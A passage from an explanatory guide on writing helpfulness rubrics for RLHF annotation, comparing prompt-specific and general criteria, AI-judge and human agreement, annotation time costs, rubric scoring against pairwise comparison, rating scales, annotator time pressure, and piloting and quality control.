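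Patel and colleagues don't separate the effect of the checklists from differences in strictness, but the number of criteria could affect scores. For example, two meal plan checklists might share seven criteria, with every criterion weighted equally. One adds a single criterion about carbohydrates, and the other adds four, one each for carbohydrates at breakfast, lunch, dinner and snacks. A plan that meets the shared seven but leaves out carbohydrates scores 88% on the shorter list and 64% on the longer one. Splitting a criterion therefore gives its topic more weight, unless the checklist's writer first sets a weight for the topic and divides it among the parts.

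### Whether prompt-specific criteria work better

*Rubrics as Rewards* directly compares general criteria with criteria written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used AI judges' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, rather than those of a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. One version scored every response against the same generic list, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than the versions with criteria for each prompt, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires.

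The comparison has two weaknesses. The generic criteria all had equal weights while the prompt-specific ones didn't, so the weights may explain part of the difference. HealthBench also grades models with prompt-specific criteria, which favours models trained on them. This advantage doesn't explain everything, because the best prompt-specific version also beat training on a simple 1-to-10 rating when Gunjal and colleagues tested both on multiple-choice science questions.

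Dhole compared four levels of detail, again with AI judges: no criteria, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that each applied to a group of similar prompts, and criteria written for the individual prompt. A judgment was correct if it preferred a physician's response to a bad one. Prompt-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy. Coarser criteria produced many ties because the judges decided that both responses met them.

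This test probably exaggerates the advantage. Dhole made the bad responses by having a model answer each prompt while following criteria from unrelated prompts. Such a response can look accurate and complete in general terms while missing most of what the user needed, and a prompt-specific checklist catches exactly that failure. Two sensible answers to the same question would be harder to tell apart.

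An older project, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), provides weaker evidence. GPT-4 listed five key features of a good response to each prompt, then rated responses by how well they showed those features. For helpfulness, the resulting preferences matched human annotators' choices 75.4% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other. But this doesn't show how much the features contributed, since GPT-4 might have done as well without them.

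Using both general and prompt-specific criteria may work best. When Goel and colleagues trained a small model to write research plans, their grader checked ten criteria for the specific problem. For each one it also applied seven general guidelines, such as whether the relevant part of the plan was detailed, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. Training raised the share of criteria the model's plans met from 12.0% to 29.7%, compared with 20.9% when the grader used only the general guidelines and 19.8% when it used only the specific criteria. The final test also used both kinds, so it favoured the combination. In a separate comparison without the checklists, AI judges also preferred the plans from the model trained with both kinds overall, though they found them less feasible.

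For helpfulness annotation, this suggests keeping a short general rubric for qualities such as clarity and adding criteria where annotators are likely to miss something. If a separate checklist for each prompt is too expensive, criteria for each type of prompt are a reasonable compromise. The criterion "Warns the user if the advice could affect their medication" would have helped with the meal plan and would apply to many other health questions.

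### How people and AI judges read the same criterion

Because AI judges often apply these checklists, each criterion needs to be clear enough that a model and a person would apply it the same way. Goel and colleagues tested this on 100 research problems, with three experts for each. Both the experts and the AI judges could count a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan satisfied all seven general guidelines, and the experts were also instructed to be strict.

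When most of the experts marked a criterion as violated, the three AI judges concurred 89% to 98% of the time. When most of them marked it as satisfied, the AI judges concurred only 22% to 49% of the time. For GPT-5 and the trained model's plans, the published rates imply roughly these figures for every 100 judgements:

| | Experts: satisfied | Experts: violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: satisfied | 25 | 1 | 26 |
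| GPT-5: violated | 59 | 15 | 74 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The high agreement on violations overstates how well GPT-5 matched the experts, because a judge that marked everything as violated would score 100% on it. Overall, the two agreed on only 40% of judgements, with a kappa of about 0.10.

Goel and colleagues think the likely cause is partial fulfilment. The experts tended to accept a plan that addressed a criterion imperfectly, while the AI judges did not. The AI judges probably followed the rule more closely, since few research plans have no weakness. But the experts may have better understood which weaknesses mattered.

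The gap isn't inevitable. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 between an AI judge and people on 664 yes/no judgements. The people were two of the paper's authors, who presumably knew what the criteria meant and had no seven-part rule to apply. Agreement also depends on the kind of quality being judged. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between AI judges and people was 88% as high as agreement between people when the rubric covered something verifiable, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective rubrics.

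To find these gaps, an author needs to compare AI judges' verdicts with human judgements of the same responses, not just with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using any human labels made AI judges agree more with each other, but not with people. The author should calculate agreement with people separately for the criteria that people marked satisfied and those they marked violated.

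### Wording criteria for partial fulfilment

The meal plan checklist has the same weakness. One criterion is "Gives the carbohydrate content of each meal", and a response might do this for 19 meals out of 21. A lenient annotator would say yes, and a strict judge would say no. The author can set a threshold or split the criterion in two:

| Wording | 0 of 21 meals | 19 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
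| "each meal" (0.7) | 0 | 0 or 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "at least 18 of the 21 meals" (0.7) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "at least half the meals" (0.4), and "every meal" (0.3) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A threshold suits cases where a small omission doesn't matter. Splitting is better when the omission matters a little, because the response then loses only some of the points. For the nut allergy, the author should allow no partial credit and write "Answer no if any meal contains nuts, even as an optional topping."

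Criteria should also specify how to treat other faults. If a response gives a figure for every meal but two are wrong, an annotator could reasonably fail it. The rubric writer can add "Answer yes even if some figures are wrong" and cover the errors in a separate accuracy criterion. The same approach could keep the benefit of Goel and colleagues' general guidelines without their all-or-nothing rule. Annotators would first answer whether the response does what the criterion asks, then tick any weaknesses in how it does so. The rubric writer could then decide how much each weakness should lower the score, and apply the same deductions to answers from human annotators and an AI judge.

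## How much detail to ask for and what it costs in time

Each split criterion, threshold or tick-box gives annotators one more decision to make. If a checklist doubles the time they spend on a response, a developer with a fixed budget gets half as many judgements. More detail is worth adding only if it improves the reward model more than the lost judgements would have.

### Where the time goes

Annotators read the prompt and responses, check facts, consult the rubric and record their ratings. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word response takes less than two minutes to read, however many criteria the rubric has.

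Checking time depends on how many claims a criterion covers. For the meal plan, an annotator can see at a glance whether response F gives carbohydrates for each meal. Checking whether the 21 figures are right, at 30 seconds each, takes over ten minutes. A rubric author could instead tell annotators to check three figures at random. This takes a minute and a half, and if five of the 21 figures are wrong, annotators will catch at least one of them 58% of the time.

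Annotators rarely need to reread a general rubric once they have done enough tasks to learn it, but they have to read a prompt-specific checklist for every prompt. Writing a reason for a rating takes much longer than recording the rating, which takes a second or two. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) timed annotators as they compared summaries, criticised them and wrote ideal ones. The criticisms averaged about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and took less time to write than the ideal summaries, which averaged about 41.

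The number of criteria is therefore a poor guide to how long annotation takes. A rubric author who needs to save time should first review the criteria that require outside research or written explanations.

### Judging several responses to one prompt

Annotators who score $n$ responses separately make $n$ judgements, while those who compare every pair make $n(n-1)/2$. A tenth response therefore adds one judgement with separate scoring and nine with pairwise comparison, because annotators must compare it with each of the others.

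An annotator can avoid most of those comparisons by ranking the responses. To place each new response, the annotator compares it with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the half it belongs in, and so on. The table shows the work involved, assuming that a different annotator judges each separate pair and so has to read both responses.

| Responses | Separate scores | Separate pairs | One ranking |
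|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 scores, 2 readings | 1 choice, 2 readings | 1 choice, 2 readings |
| 4 | 4 scores, 4 readings | 6 choices, 12 readings | up to 5 choices, 4 readings |
| 9 | 9 scores, 9 readings | 36 choices, 72 readings | up to 21 choices, 9 readings |

Ranking nine responses gives all 36 pairwise comparisons, and the annotator reads nine responses instead of 72. In practice annotators read more than nine, because few people can remember nine long responses without rereading some. The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 separate judgements, because they aren't independent. If the annotator misreads one response and ranks it first instead of last, all eight pairs that include it will be wrong.

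### A detailed rubric against a quick comparison

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed scoring is worth the time it takes. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and used 30 tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms. In one task, the model had to read a complaint and draft questions for a first interview with the defendant.

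Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs. The researchers prompted it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. This gave them an intended order of quality that didn't come from either method of judging.

For each task, a lawyer judged three outputs, one from each level. The lawyers alternated between rubrics and pairwise comparisons from one task to the next. In rubric tasks, they scored each output against two to 26 criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Some criteria subtracted points for faults such as invented facts. In comparison tasks, the lawyers chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed.

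| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time for each | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| How often the better output won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.15 | 0.91 |

"Better" here means intended to be better, and a tied rubric score counts as half a win. The gap of 12.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The last row gives the results when Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task. Individual comparisons were only modestly accurate, but combining them produced nearly the intended order, while combining the rubric scores hardly helped.

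The results on individual criteria help explain why the scores did so badly. Yang and colleagues compared the points that outputs from different levels received on the same criterion, and about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Where the points differed, the better output had more of them only 53% to 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. The lawyers had spent most of their scoring time on criteria that didn't separate the outputs.

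A straight line fitted to the times for the 30 tasks starts at about nine minutes for a set of three judgements and adds about 22 seconds per criterion. The 22 seconds is only a rough estimate, because the published times don't separate the two methods and tasks with many criteria probably also had longer outputs. But the high starting point suggests that annotators would still have needed most of the time even with a very short rubric.

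### Objections to the comparison result

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the output meant to be better was also longer. The lawyers can't have picked the longer one every time, or they would have been right 99.3% of the time, but length could still have influenced them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the worse output rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and the rewriting changed nothing else. The excellent output then gets a boost of $L$ from length and $Q$ from everything else:

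$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

So $L$ is 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ is 7.0, and about 66% of the advantage above chance is associated with length. Some of this may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. The rewritten outputs may also have improved in substance as they got longer.

The lawyers may also have saved time by skimming. The differences in length imply that three outputs totaled roughly 4,500 words, which would take almost 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three comparisons at the median speed took less than six minutes.

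The intended order is also open to question. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the "better" output in only 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully or had a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt.

Finally, the supplied rubrics may have been poor, in which case the experiment shows little about rubrics in general. Yang and colleagues checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, though most of those matched completeness. Penalties also caused problems, at least for AI judges. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the excellent outputs had higher average scores than the intermediate ones on 37% of tasks. Removing the penalties raised that figure to 83%. With the lawyers' scores, it rose only from 57% to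 63%.

Rubric scores show why one output beat another, which a developer needs to know to fix a model or defend a decision. Yang and colleagues suggest combining rubric scoring with direct comparison, for instance by letting annotators consult a rubric while they compare outputs.

### Information per minute

The two methods can be compared by how much information each gives per minute of annotator time. Suppose each label correctly identifies the better of two outputs with probability $w$, and score right labels as +1 and wrong ones as −1. After $n$ independent labels, the better output's expected lead is $n(2w-1)$, while chance moves the total by about $\sqrt{n}$ when $w$ is close to a half. The lead is therefore distinguishable from chance once $n$ is large compared with $1/(2w-1)^2$, so the information in one label is roughly proportional to $(2w-1)^2$. Dividing this by the time per label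 gives the information per minute.

For comparisons, that is $(2 \times 0.669 - 1)^2 / 1.92 \approx 0.060$. For rubric scores, it is $(2 \times 0.542 - 1)^2 / 4.73 \approx 0.0015$, which is 40 times lower. Three scores imply three pairwise verdicts, so the time per score equals the time per verdict here. Removing the 66% associated with length reduces the comparison figure to about 0.007. The last two columns show what this means for a developer who wants a majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

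| Method | Accuracy of one label | Information per minute | Labels needed | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 66.9% | 0.060 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Comparisons, without length | 55.8% | 0.007 | about 200 | 6 |
| Rubric scores | 54.2% | 0.0015 | about 380 | 30 |

The calculation assumes that the intended order is correct and that annotators make independent errors. The independence assumption fits the comparisons quite well. With about 17 judgements for each pair of quality levels, it predicts that pooled comparisons would get the order right 93% of the time, and the actual figure was 91%. For pooled rubric scores, it predicts 64%, but the actual figure was 57%, perhaps because errors built into the criteria affected all the lawyers' scores.

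The rubric figure also needs more caution than the table suggests. It isn't adjusted for length, because Yang and colleagues ran the length test only on comparisons. Adjusting it could lower it, since a longer output has more chances to satisfy a completeness criterion, although longer outputs also gave GPT-5.4 more to penalise. The adjusted comparison figure is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the part not associated with length runs from 6% to 57% of the original advantage, or 0.0002 to 0.019 per minute. This range includes the rubric's 0.0015, so it isn't clear that comparisons would still be more efficient if length carried no weight.

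Two other features of the experiment favoured comparisons. Each task had three outputs, the only number above one that gives as many scores as pairs. With nine outputs, nine scores would take 43 minutes and imply 36 verdicts, which cuts the time per verdict to 1.2 minutes. The calculation also counts a rubric score only as a vote for one output, ignoring the size of the gap and the reasons behind it.

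A developer budgeting from these numbers should also allow more time per judgement than the medians. The lawyers spent 242 hours on about 3,000 timed judgements, a mean of 4.8 minutes each, which is higher than the median because a few judgements took far longer than the rest.

### Where finer detail wins

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, found that detailed feedback did better on one task. A language model answered factual questions using Wikipedia passages that annotators could also see. In one version, annotators marked each irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent stretch of an answer and each claim that the passages didn't support. They also marked the sentences in the passages that contained information the answer had left out, and then corrected the answer. In the other, the same annotators compared the overall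 quality of four answers in all six possible pairs.

Detailed and less detailed feedback both took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. In that time, annotators judged one answer in the detailed version and four in the other, so detailed feedback cost four times as much per answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more, but this is true only per question.

Annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. Since 75% of answers were incomplete, annotators would agree on completeness about 63% of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.60. Agreement was lower on overall comparisons, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the comparisons' less concrete definitions.

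Annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, so the researchers reduced the marks to a yes or no for each sentence or part of a sentence. They also merged the five types of error, one of which, incoherence, made up only 1% of the errors, into two. A rubric's author could run a small trial to find out which distinctions annotators can make reliably, then ask only for those, which could save annotators some work.

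Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each type of feedback. The completeness model correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model correctly predicted annotators' choices 57.2% of the time. The models predicted different labels, so these percentages don't show that one model was better than the other. A program derived the completeness labels from the annotators' corrected answers, and those labels may have been more consistent than people's choices.

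Comparing the trained language models is a fairer test. On 200 questions, annotators rated answers from the model trained on detailed feedback more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time, with ties in the rest. That model also made fewer factual and relevance errors. Annotators rated its answer better overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce.

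Detailed feedback also let the developers weight each quality separately, which a single overall preference doesn't allow. By changing the weight on relevance, they could shorten the average answer by about a third without collecting new labels.

Several differences from the legal experiment could explain why detail helped here. The answers were short, and annotators could check every claim against passages on the same screen. Most importantly, Wu and colleagues used the marks to reward or penalise particular sentences, whereas the legal rubrics reduced each output to one total. A developer who plans to add up the scores and record only which output won will discard much of what annotators recorded.

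### How many rating levels to offer

More rating levels let annotators record smaller differences, but those differences may be mostly error. We can estimate how quickly the benefit runs out with a simple model. It assumes that response quality and each annotator's errors follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the boundaries between levels are in the best possible places.

| Levels | Variation in true quality that one rating explains | Chance that two unrelated responses tie |
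|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | 46% | 23% |
| 7 | 48% | 17% |
| 9 | 49% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 0% |

Ratings on seven levels explain only two percentage points more of the variation than ratings on five. Averaging two annotators' five-level ratings explains about 63%. With errors this large, a developer should therefore add annotators before adding levels. If annotators make much smaller errors, extra levels are worth more.

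Extra levels reduce ties, which helps if the developer has to use the scores to pick the better of two responses. But each added level needs a description, and annotators can disagree at every boundary between levels. Five criteria with seven levels each have 30 boundaries, compared with 20 for five levels each.

Real ratings rarely spread out as neatly as the model assumes. For example, HelpSteer2's coherence ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Splitting the top level of such a scale might help, but adding a level at the bottom would not. Five levels are a reasonable starting point, and the rubric's author can merge any two that annotators can't tell apart.

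### Time limits at work

Annotators often have less time than a rubric needs. In 2023, Bloomberg saw documents showing that Google's contract annotators had to apply convoluted instructions to answers about subjects such as medication doses and state laws. According to OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*, which quotes Bloomberg's report, some deadlines were as short as three minutes. Reading two 400-word responses takes longer than that.

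*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said this time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted dissatisfied workers, and it included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbots.

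A time estimate can become a hard limit when annotators aren't paid for work beyond it. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about five-minute limits for reviewing videos that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Another had to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text in five minutes. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert whose client, a leading AI lab, cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. These complaints seem to be common. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) cites a journalist's interviews with more than 30 annotators, nearly all of whom described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay.

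An annotator who is short of time has an incentive to drop whatever takes longest, which is usually checking facts. The form still requires an accuracy rating, so the annotator has to guess, and the easiest way is to go by an overall impression of the response (the halo effect). The developer then pays for accuracy ratings that mostly measure that impression. Annotators are also most likely to skip long or difficult tasks, so the reward model learns little about those tasks.

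JudgmentBench hints that slower judgements are better. The better output won 64.9% of comparisons in the faster half of evaluations and 70.8% in the slower half. By the $(2w-1)^2$ measure, each slower comparison carried about twice as much information. However, the lawyers who took longer may also have been more diligent or had easier tasks.

Before setting a time limit, a rubric's author should time careful annotators on the longest prompts as well as typical ones. If the budget doesn't allow that much time, the author should remove criteria until the work fits, and pay annotators for extra time on unusually long tasks.

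### When to add or cut a criterion

The information calculation also gives a test for a single criterion. Suppose annotators take $t$ minutes per comparison and pick the right response with probability $w$. Adding a criterion raises these to $t'$ and $w'$. The criterion pays for itself if

$$\frac{(2w'-1)^2}{(2w-1)^2} > \frac{t'}{t}$$

For example, if annotators take four minutes and are right 70% of the time, a fact check that adds two minutes has to raise their accuracy to at least 74.5%. A tick-box that adds 15 seconds only has to raise it to 70.6%. The author can estimate both accuracies by trying each version of the rubric on pairs for which experts have agreed on an answer. This takes many pairs, because with 200, chance alone typically moves each percentage by about three points.

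Some criteria are worth including even if they fail the test. The formula treats errors as random, but more data doesn't remove errors that annotators share, so a criterion that stops them all from overlooking false claims can be worth several minutes. A criterion may also be worth including because it catches a rare but dangerous failure, such as nuts in the meal plan, or shows the developer what to fix.

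Criteria of this last kind don't need to apply to every response. At two minutes each, 10,000 comparisons take 333 hours. Adding a five-minute rubric to all of them would take another 833 hours, but adding it to a random tenth would take only 83 and still give the developer 1,000 detailed records. An author who isn't sure whether a criterion is worth the time can try it on that tenth first. If it never changes which response annotators prefer, the author should cut it unless it is meant to catch a rare and serious failure.

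## Piloting the rubric, training annotators and revising

Authors know what they meant, so they often miss what their rubric leaves open. A pilot tests the text on other people before the developer pays for thousands of labels. It has five steps:

1. The authors annotate a set of items themselves, using only the written rubric.
2. A few people who didn't write the rubric annotate the same items independently.
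3. The authors sort the disagreements by cause.
4. They revise the text wherever it caused a disagreement.
5. New annotators try the revised version on fresh items.

### The authors go first

Mercor, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, advises instruction writers in *Writing great instructions* to do a couple of tasks themselves and write down the steps as they go. A couple is probably too few for a helpfulness rubric. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine programmers wrote criteria for judging how well a language model had picked out names, such as company names, from tweets. Two graded some outputs before settling on criteria, and in doing so one of them found rules that weren't in the original task description. Others regretted starting with the criteria, and one said everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first.

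Even briefly trying out a rubric can expose drafting errors. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference tell annotators to base the strength of a preference on the difference between two helpfulness ratings. A difference of 0 to 1 means "slightly better", and a difference of 1 to 2 means "better". A difference of exactly 1 fits both labels, which an author would notice after rating two responses 4 and 3.

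If the rubric's writers disagree, they should settle that before involving anyone else. They can reuse their agreed answers to train annotators and check the annotators' work. Coyne mentions an early RLHF project in which researchers guided annotators with written instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves.

### Sorting eighteen disagreements

Suppose two annotators use a draft rubric for a homework assistant on 60 pairs of responses. They choose the same winner in 42 pairs, so agreement is 70%. For each of the other 18, the author asks both annotators to write down their reasons, and the sentence in the rubric that supports them, before they see each other's choices. (An annotator who hears from a confident colleague first may back down, and the author would then mistake a real disagreement for a slip.)

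When two annotators disagree about a pair of responses, and one rereads the pair and finds an error in their own work, the cause was a slip. If both cite the same rubric sentence but interpret it differently, its wording is unclear. If neither can find a relevant sentence, the rubric is missing a case. If they agree on the facts and on what the rubric requires but still prefer different responses, they have a real difference of view.

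| Cause | Pairs | Example | What the author does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 5 | One annotator missed a wrong unit in the last line of a physics answer | Leaves the text alone, but checks whether annotators had enough time |
| Unclear text | 6 | The rubric says "keep it short", and one annotator counted the steps of a calculation as padding | Writes "Prefer the shorter response only if it leaves out no step the student needs", and adds the pair as a worked example |
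| Missing case | 4 | A student asked for a finished essay. One response wrote it and the other offered an outline | Adds "If the student will be graded on the work, prefer help with writing it to a finished text" |
| Real difference of view | 3 | Two correct explanations of fractions, one of them with a joke | Chooses a rule and records it, or keeps both labels |

The new rule about essays covers all graded work, because a rule about this one essay would rarely apply again. With only two annotators, the author can't tell whether people split evenly over the joke or whether one annotator is unusual. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology on how to divide a fixed number of judgements. Covering many items with a few annotators each worked best for finding the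 majority view, but capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten annotators per item. The author could therefore keep two or three annotators on most pairs and ask ten more people about the three pairs that seem to be matters of taste.

Wang and colleagues had revised NVIDIA's guidelines by the time of HelpSteer3-Preference, fixing three of the faults described earlier. The level descriptions for coherence now mention repetition, the checkbox for false premises has the same meaning throughout, and the upper levels of complexity depend on who could understand a response instead of who could have written it. But the correctness levels still rely on "mostly" and "small amount", so two annotators could rate the Brazil answers differently.

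### How many pairs the test needs

Sixty pairs are enough to find faults but not to measure agreement precisely. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{60}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.12$$

so the rubric's true agreement could be anywhere from 58% to 82%. Suppose the author hopes that the revision raises agreement to 80%. The number of pairs needed for each version is

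$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.20)}{(0.80 - 0.70)^2} \approx 290$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 pairs per version.

With two annotators per pair, testing both versions on 290 pairs takes 1,160 judgements. Adding a third annotator allows three comparisons between annotators on each pair instead of one, so the author needs about 160 pairs per version, or 960 judgements in total.

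Testing both versions on the same fresh pairs can reduce the number of judgements further. If the revision turns disagreement into agreement on 15% of pairs and agreement into disagreement on 5%, about 155 pairs are enough, or 620 judgements. Each version needs its own annotators, since people who have read one version may remember it when they use the other.

The revised rubric has to be tested on new pairs because reusing the original ones makes it look better than it is. Suppose the author gives only the 18 disputed pairs to two new annotators. Even if both guess, they will agree on about nine. Adding those to the 42 pairs that the first annotators agreed on gives 51 out of 60, so agreement appears to rise from 70% to 85% even if the rubric hasn't changed.

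The author may also have written rules that suit those 60 pairs and few others. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this concern about people who revise their criteria while reading outputs. When its participants did this, some themes became less common in their criteria, perhaps because those outputs narrowed their attention. If a revision helps on the old pairs but not on new ones, the author has probably fitted the rubric too closely to the pilot pairs.

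### Agreement on each criterion

A single agreement figure doesn't show which part of a rubric needs work. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations labeled on six criteria. They checked the labels against a second round of annotation, which covered 50 of the conversations and used the written guidelines but not the original labels.

| Criterion | Possible answers | Kappa |
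|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Four levels | 0.87 |
| Satisfaction | Four levels | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | Four levels | 0.78 |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 0.62 |
| Specificity | Four levels | 0.57 |
| Response length | Too brief, too verbose, just right | 0.51 |

An author could not tell what to edit from the average of 0.69, but could from the separate figures. Disagreements about accuracy typically came from borderline cases in which only one round of annotation treated an omission as a factual error. HelpSteer's correctness criterion made the same confusion likely, and a sentence telling annotators to ignore omissions might remove much of it. For length, the difficult boundary was between "just right" and "too brief", so a worked example would help most there.

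The kappas don't measure how often two people agree about real chats, because a language model wrote the conversations and the original labels date from that stage. The four-level criteria use weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, so length's 0.51 isn't directly comparable with naturalness's 0.87. Comparing specificity with naturalness is fairer, and their kappas still differ by 0.30. With only 50 conversations, the unweighted figures could be off by roughly 0.25 either way, so accuracy may be no easier to judge than length.

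Agreement also depends on the responses being judged. In another test, Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges apply the same yes/no criteria to reports from three AI research systems. The judges agreed on 83% of verdicts for the weakest system (kappa 0.65) but only 75% for the strongest (kappa 0.40). If people also find good responses harder to judge, a pilot that uses an old model's responses will overstate how often annotators will agree about the current model's responses.

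### Training and quality control

HelpSteer's roughly 200 annotators first did preliminary assignments, including an English check, then took a training course that ended with the 35-response test. Scale AI, which recruited them, ran automated checks and had at least two people review each annotation. NVIDIA then did its own checks. Wang and colleagues started with four responses to each of 10,459 prompts and kept 37,120 annotated responses, which implies that they discarded about 11%.

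A 35-item test can't reliably separate annotators of similar ability. If the pass mark is 75%, someone who gives the intended rating 70% of the time has a 23% chance of passing, while someone who gives it 80% of the time has a 25% chance of failing. Developers therefore need to keep checking annotators' work after the test.

InstructGPT's annotators had onboarding, written instructions and a shared chat room. All 19 annotators surveyed agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. Yet the annotators who produced the training data disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time. Rubric designers therefore need to measure agreement even when annotators say the rubric is clear.

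*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a separate group of annotators who hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other more often than those who had. This is only weak evidence against screening, because the test largely measured sensitivity to harmful content and the two groups may have judged different responses.

HelpSteer3-Preference relied on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, programming annotators needed work experience in software, and multilingual annotators needed to be fluent in the language. They could use a search engine but not AI tools, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each preference. Three to five people judged each pair, on a scale with three strengths of preference in each direction (−3 to 3, without 0). The team then cleaned the data in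 three steps:

- It removed a pair if any annotator considered neither response valid.
- It kept the three preferences that were closest together.
- It removed the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.

After this cleaning, weighted kappa was 0.89. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the cleaning, but the cleaning alone can produce a high kappa. If three annotators chose one of the six options at random, the last cleaning step would remove 72% of pairs, and weighted kappa on the rest would be 0.83. NVIDIA's annotators clearly weren't guessing, since reward models trained on their preferences beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two benchmarks. But a developer who filters labels this way should also report agreement before filtering and the share of pairs removed.

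Some annotators guess. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* cites an annotator for several companies who admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. To catch this, a developer can mix in check items, which are pairs whose answer the rubric's authors have already agreed on. Someone who guesses has a 6% chance of getting 14 or more out of 20 right, compared with 91% for someone who is right 80% of the time.

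Check items are less likely to catch annotators who secretly ask a chatbot, because the chatbot may well answer those items correctly. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, agreement will rise even though the labels no longer record people's judgements.

### Published agreement figures

One more project belongs in the comparison. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. With ties set aside, the groups gave the same verdict 77% of the time and opposite verdicts 6.5% of the time. (In the remaining cases, presumably only one group called a tie.)

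| Project and annotators | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training annotators | Rank responses | Raw agreement | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT, separate group | Rank responses | Raw agreement | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| OpenAI's 2020 summary project, researchers | Compare summaries | Raw agreement | 73% ± 4 |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained annotators and the public | Choose the better response | Raw agreement, ties set aside | 77% |
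| HealthBench, physicians | Apply yes/no criteria | Raw agreement | 77.5% |
| HelpSteer, 12 volunteers | Rank three models' responses | Fleiss' kappa | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer2 | Rate helpfulness on five levels | Kappa before and after cleaning | 0.47, 0.79 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Choose one of six strengths | Weighted kappa after cleaning | 0.89 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. HealthBench's physicians have higher raw agreement than InstructGPT's training annotators but a lower kappa, because most of their answers were "yes". HelpSteer's volunteers had a kappa of only 0.38, but if that figure is based on choices between two responses, with chance agreement of one half, it corresponds to raw agreement of about 69%, not far below InstructGPT's. To tell whether a rubric is improving, its author should compare versions of it on the same items.

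### How standards drift

Annotators' standards can change even if the rubric doesn't. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, five of the nine programmers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much outputs varied, they required only that most of the words be proper nouns. One of these two also gave a bad grade twice just to be consistent with earlier grades.

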